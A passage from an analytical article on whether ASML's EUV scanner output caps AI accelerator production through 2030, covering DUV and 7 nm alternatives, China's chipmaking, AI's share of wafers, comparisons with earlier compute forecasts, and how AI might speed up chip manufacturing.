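Patel's forecast also didn't reflect ASML's room to expand. Fouquet said the company could achieve both 30% increases by using its existing clean rooms better. In September 2026 it began building a second large campus in Eindhoven, which could raise output further if it opens before the end of the decade.

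Buyers could easily afford faster expansion. By Patel's figures, 3.5 scanners cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs about $50 billion. Doubling the scanners' price would add 2.4% to the cost of the first gigawatt, and much less per gigawatt over the ten years or more that a scanner can last. ASML has usually raised prices no faster than performance, according to Patel. Dassen said in July that the current market gave the company more freedom to raise prices, but that long lead times would delay the effect.

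Spending more won't immediately increase the supply of mirrors, but firm orders for 2029 and 2030 would give Zeiss and other suppliers a reason to hire and build.

### Could older processes fill the gap?

Chipmakers can also make accelerators without EUV. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Dylan Patel, suggested returning to 7 nm processes, which can use DUV scanners and multiple patterning. He thought 7 nm wafers might add 50 or even 100 GW. Nvidia's A100, made on a 7 nm process, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The much newer B100 performs a little over 1,000 trillion, only about three times as many, and part of that gain comes from better design, which an updated 7 nm chip could also use.

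His own wafer figures imply less than that. He assumed production of about 150,000 7 nm wafers a month, or 1.8 million a year. At 55,000 logic wafers per gigawatt, the ratio for Rubin, that would be enough for 33 GW. If the chips from a 7 nm wafer drew half as much power as those from a 3 nm wafer, the same output would be enough for only 16 GW. Other products already use most 7 nm wafers, so a larger contribution would require new fabs. Those would compete with 3 nm fabs for clean rooms, etch tools and staff.

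Dylan Patel objected for a different reason, which is that a less advanced process puts less computing on each chip. A large language model runs on many accelerator chips at once, so it then has to use more of them and send more data between them. Moving data between chips is much slower than moving it within one. On-chip connections carry at least tens of terabytes a second, connections within a rack about one terabyte, and connections between racks about a tenth of a terabyte.

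As evidence, he compared Blackwell with Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. Blackwell performed about 20 times better when running the language models DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens a second, although raw computing speed differed by only two or three times. But he also noted that the two generations use the same process node, so finer transistors can't explain the gap, which must come mainly from design, networking and packaging. This shows how much an accelerator can improve without EUV.

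Patel agrees that some of these improvements, especially in packaging, would work at 7 nm, but says others would not. He thinks companies might bring back older processes if they became desperate enough for computing power. Even then, the HBM would need EUV unless memory makers also returned to older generations of DRAM.

### China without EUV

China is the main real-world test of this substitution because export controls prevent it from buying EUV scanners. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's Ascend accelerators on a 7 nm-class process that uses DUV and multiple patterning. Huawei has also made up for weaker chips by packaging two dies together in its Ascend 910C.

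The process lowers both yield and volume. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips was close to 40%, up from about 20% a year earlier. The improvement suggests the process can become economical, though more than half of the chips were still unusable. SMIC has probably improved further since then.

China still depends on foreign scanners, even for DUV. Patel says all of China's 7 nm and 14 nm capacity uses ASML machines. Chinese companies account for about 20% of ASML's sales in 2026, mainly for less advanced logic. Plasma etching is less of an obstacle, since Chinese toolmakers such as AMEC and Naura already supply etchers to domestic fabs. Multiple patterning increases demand for etchers.

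China is also developing its own EUV scanner. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for chips by 2028, while people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to make many of them. ASML took five to seven years to go from working machines to mass production.

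He is more optimistic about DUV, and guesses that by 2030 China could make around 100 scanners a year entirely with domestic parts, though he calls this "a shot in the dark". ASML plans to raise its output of immersion scanners from about 130 in 2026 to 170 in 2027 and possibly 220 in 2028.

China's experience shows that fabs can make useful accelerators without EUV, but it may understate what TSMC could do with DUV. Export controls also restrict China's access to other tools and to HBM, so DUV is not the only reason for its low output. TSMC would have experienced staff and a full choice of equipment. With DUV, it would still need many more process steps and wafers to produce the same computing power, so DUV would probably supplement EUV before 2030 rather than replace it.

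### How much of the capacity would go to AI?

EUV scanners also make chips for phones, PCs and ordinary servers. Patel expected the United States to add about 20 GW of data-centre capacity in 2026. If all of it used Rubin chips, making them would have occupied about 70 scanners for a year, roughly a quarter of those installed. Many of the chips were Blackwells, which need fewer EUV layers, but other countries also added capacity, so this is a rough estimate.

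The table shows how many gigawatts of AI chips the industry could make each year under different assumptions. It uses 90% uptime and 2 million exposures per gigawatt:

| Scanners | Wafers per hour | 30% for AI | 60% for AI | 100% for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75 | 53 GW | 106 GW | 177 GW |
| 600 | 110 | 78 GW | 156 GW | 260 GW |
| 700 | 50 | 41 GW | 83 GW | 138 GW |
| 700 | 75 | 62 GW | 124 GW | 207 GW |
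| 700 | 110 | 91 GW | 182 GW | 304 GW |
| 850 | 75 | 75 GW | 151 GW | 251 GW |
| 850 | 110 | 111 GW | 221 GW | 369 GW |

About 600 scanners could contribute to accelerators that ship in 2030. The 850-scanner row is close to the total at the end of that year if ASML's output grows 30% a year.

AI's share of wafers matters most in this table, and it depends more on prices than on technology. AI companies can outbid phone makers for wafers, but phone and PC chips become more valuable as they grow scarce. Governments might also object if consumer electronics became unaffordable. A 100% share is therefore a theoretical limit.

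Other inputs could limit AI chip production before EUV exposures do. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, 200 GW a year would require about 920,000 wafers a month at 3 nm alone. SEMI forecast that the entire world's advanced capacity would be 1.16 million wafers a month in 2026. The DRAM would take another 2.8 million wafers a month, probably more than the whole memory industry can make today. Chipmakers would have to start building most of the fabs needed for this by 2027 or early 2028.

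Money may be an even tighter limit. At $50 billion per gigawatt, 200 GW would cost $10 trillion a year, about a third of the annual output of the United States. Patel put spending across the AI supply chain at around $1 trillion in 2026. If AI revenue doesn't grow enough to support ten times that investment, demand will level off well before scanner supply becomes the limit.

EUV becomes the binding constraint only if AI companies can pay for this growth and chipmakers build enough fabs. Patel may be right that this will happen by 2029, but his calculation gives the upper limit set by the scanners and doesn't show that these conditions will be met.

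### Gigawatts and computing power

Computing power can keep growing under a fixed ceiling in gigawatts, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. If a redesigned accelerator performs twice as many operations with the same wafers and power, the scanners can still support 200 GW a year, but those 200 GW provide twice the computing power.

The gigawatt ceiling can also fall without any loss of computing power. If a new chip used the same amount of silicon and performed the same number of operations on half the power, one gigawatt would run twice as many chips and require twice as many wafers. The ceiling would drop to 100 GW, but the industry could still make as much computing power as before. The scanners limit the number of wafers, so the most useful measure of progress is computing power per wafer.

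Growth rates make the ceiling easier to compare with other forecasts. Growth from 20 GW in 2026 to 200 GW in 2030 would average 78% a year. If each wafer also provided 35% more computing power every year, the computing power of new chips could grow about 2.4-fold annually. Starting from a worldwide figure of 30 GW instead of 20 would reduce that to about 2.2-fold.

### What earlier forecasts expected

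In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether developers could keep increasing the computing power used to train their largest models. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chip production as the tightest constraints. It estimated that chipmakers could supply such a run with the equivalent of about 100 million H100s (range: 20 million to 400 million).

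The study identified packaging and HBM as the main obstacles to making more accelerators. Epoch AI's own later estimates support this for 2025, but in 2026 the shortage spread to 3 nm wafers. The binding constraint changed within two years, so a forecast based on any single input can quickly become outdated.

Patel's ceiling is consistent with the upper part of that range. SemiAnalysis's figures imply about six Rubins per 3 nm wafer, or around 350,000 per gigawatt. By Patel's figures, each Rubin performs about five times as many 16-bit operations as an H100, so 200 GW of Rubins would match about 350 million H100s. However, Patel's estimate covers all chips made in a year, while Epoch AI's covers what a single training run could use after chips had gone to other companies and uses.

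The compute forecast published with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, runs only to December 2027. It projects that the world's AI computing power will rise from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million by that date. The total grows about 2.25-fold a year, with a factor of 1.65 from making more chips and 1.35 from making better ones.

So far the forecast looks reasonable. At that rate, the world would have had the equivalent of about 18 million H100s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI counted more than 15 million, slightly below the forecast, but it also estimated that computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, faster than the forecast assumed.

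If Patel's ceiling holds, that faster rate can't continue until 2030. Over four years, 3.3-fold annual growth would multiply yearly production of computing power by almost 120, while 2.4-fold annual growth would multiply it by about 33. The ceiling would slow the growth of AI computing power considerably but still allow a large increase.

### Could AI speed up chip production?

All of these forecasts could prove too low if advanced AI speeds up chipmaking. The strongest argument for this is that AI could help engineers find better recipes, raise yields, keep scanners busier and design more efficient accelerators, all with existing fabs.

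These gains multiply. Suppose AI raises the share of usable dies from 60% to 80%, gets 10% more exposures from each scanner and increases computing power per unit of silicon by 50%. The same factories would then produce 2.2 times as much computing power (1.33 × 1.1 × 1.5). In 2026, after only months of looking for extra capacity, ASML found a way to raise EUV output by almost 70% over two years without new clean rooms, which also suggests that complex factories have room for improvement.

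AI could also shorten the development of new machines by helping engineers simulate optics and light sources more accurately, diagnose failures sooner and build fewer prototypes. If capable robots became available, they could help build fabs and polish mirrors, tasks for which a shortage of skilled workers now slows expansion. Much of the delay at TSMC's first Arizona fab, for example, was not caused by physical limits.

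But some of these improvements happen only once. Yield can't exceed 100%, and a scanner that already runs 95% of the time has little idle time left to use. After that, making more wafers requires more machines and factories.

Even if AI could design a better accelerator overnight, making and shipping it in volume would still take about 33 weeks. AI running on the new chips could therefore help design the next ones at most about 1.6 times a year.

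Expanding the supply of scanners takes even longer. Suppose AI systems as capable as the best engineers appear in January 2028, and ASML and Zeiss immediately decide to expand. If it takes 24 months to build the factories and scanners, six months to install the scanners and eight months to make and package the chips, the first extra accelerators ship in March 2031. If AI halves the time needed for the first two stages but not the third, they ship in December 2029.

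So even a dramatic speed-up in 2028 would have little effect on how many scanners are making AI chips before 2030. It could have a large effect in the early 2030s, because companies could expand again sooner. The size of that effect depends mainly on whether AI can speed up construction and precision manufacturing as well as office work. Better software would improve yields and designs within a year or two, but the machines would still need physical assembly.

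### Forecasts over one, three and ten years

For the next year, the supply of accelerators depends mostly on factories that already exist or are nearly finished. A wafer has to start by about mid-May 2027 to ship in an accelerator that year, so scanners that ASML delivers later in 2027 will hardly affect that year's supply. The main uncertainties are yield, HBM, packaging and how many wafers TSMC moves from phones to AI. A one-year forecast should start from current wafer, memory and packaging capacity, and allow for upgrades and better yields.

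The number of scanners is fairly predictable over three years. ASML has already sold almost all of its 2027 EUV output and many of the machines it plans for 2028. If it builds 143 in 2029 instead of 110, the total at the end of that year will be only about 5% higher than the roughly 645 otherwise expected. Capacity is almost 50% higher at 110 wafers an hour than at 75, and doubling AI's share of that capacity doubles the number of AI chips. A three-year forecast that guesses throughput and AI's share is therefore very uncertain, even if its scanner count is precise.

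Patel's argument is least useful for a ten-year forecast. Starting from 110 scanners in 2028, ASML's annual output would reach about 240 by 2036 if it grew by 10% a year, and about 900 if it grew by 30%. By then, suppliers will have had time to build new factories and train staff, China may be mass-producing its own EUV scanners, and AI may be doing much of the engineering. The randomness of photons will still force fabs to trade speed against accuracy, but it doesn't limit how many scanners they can run in parallel.
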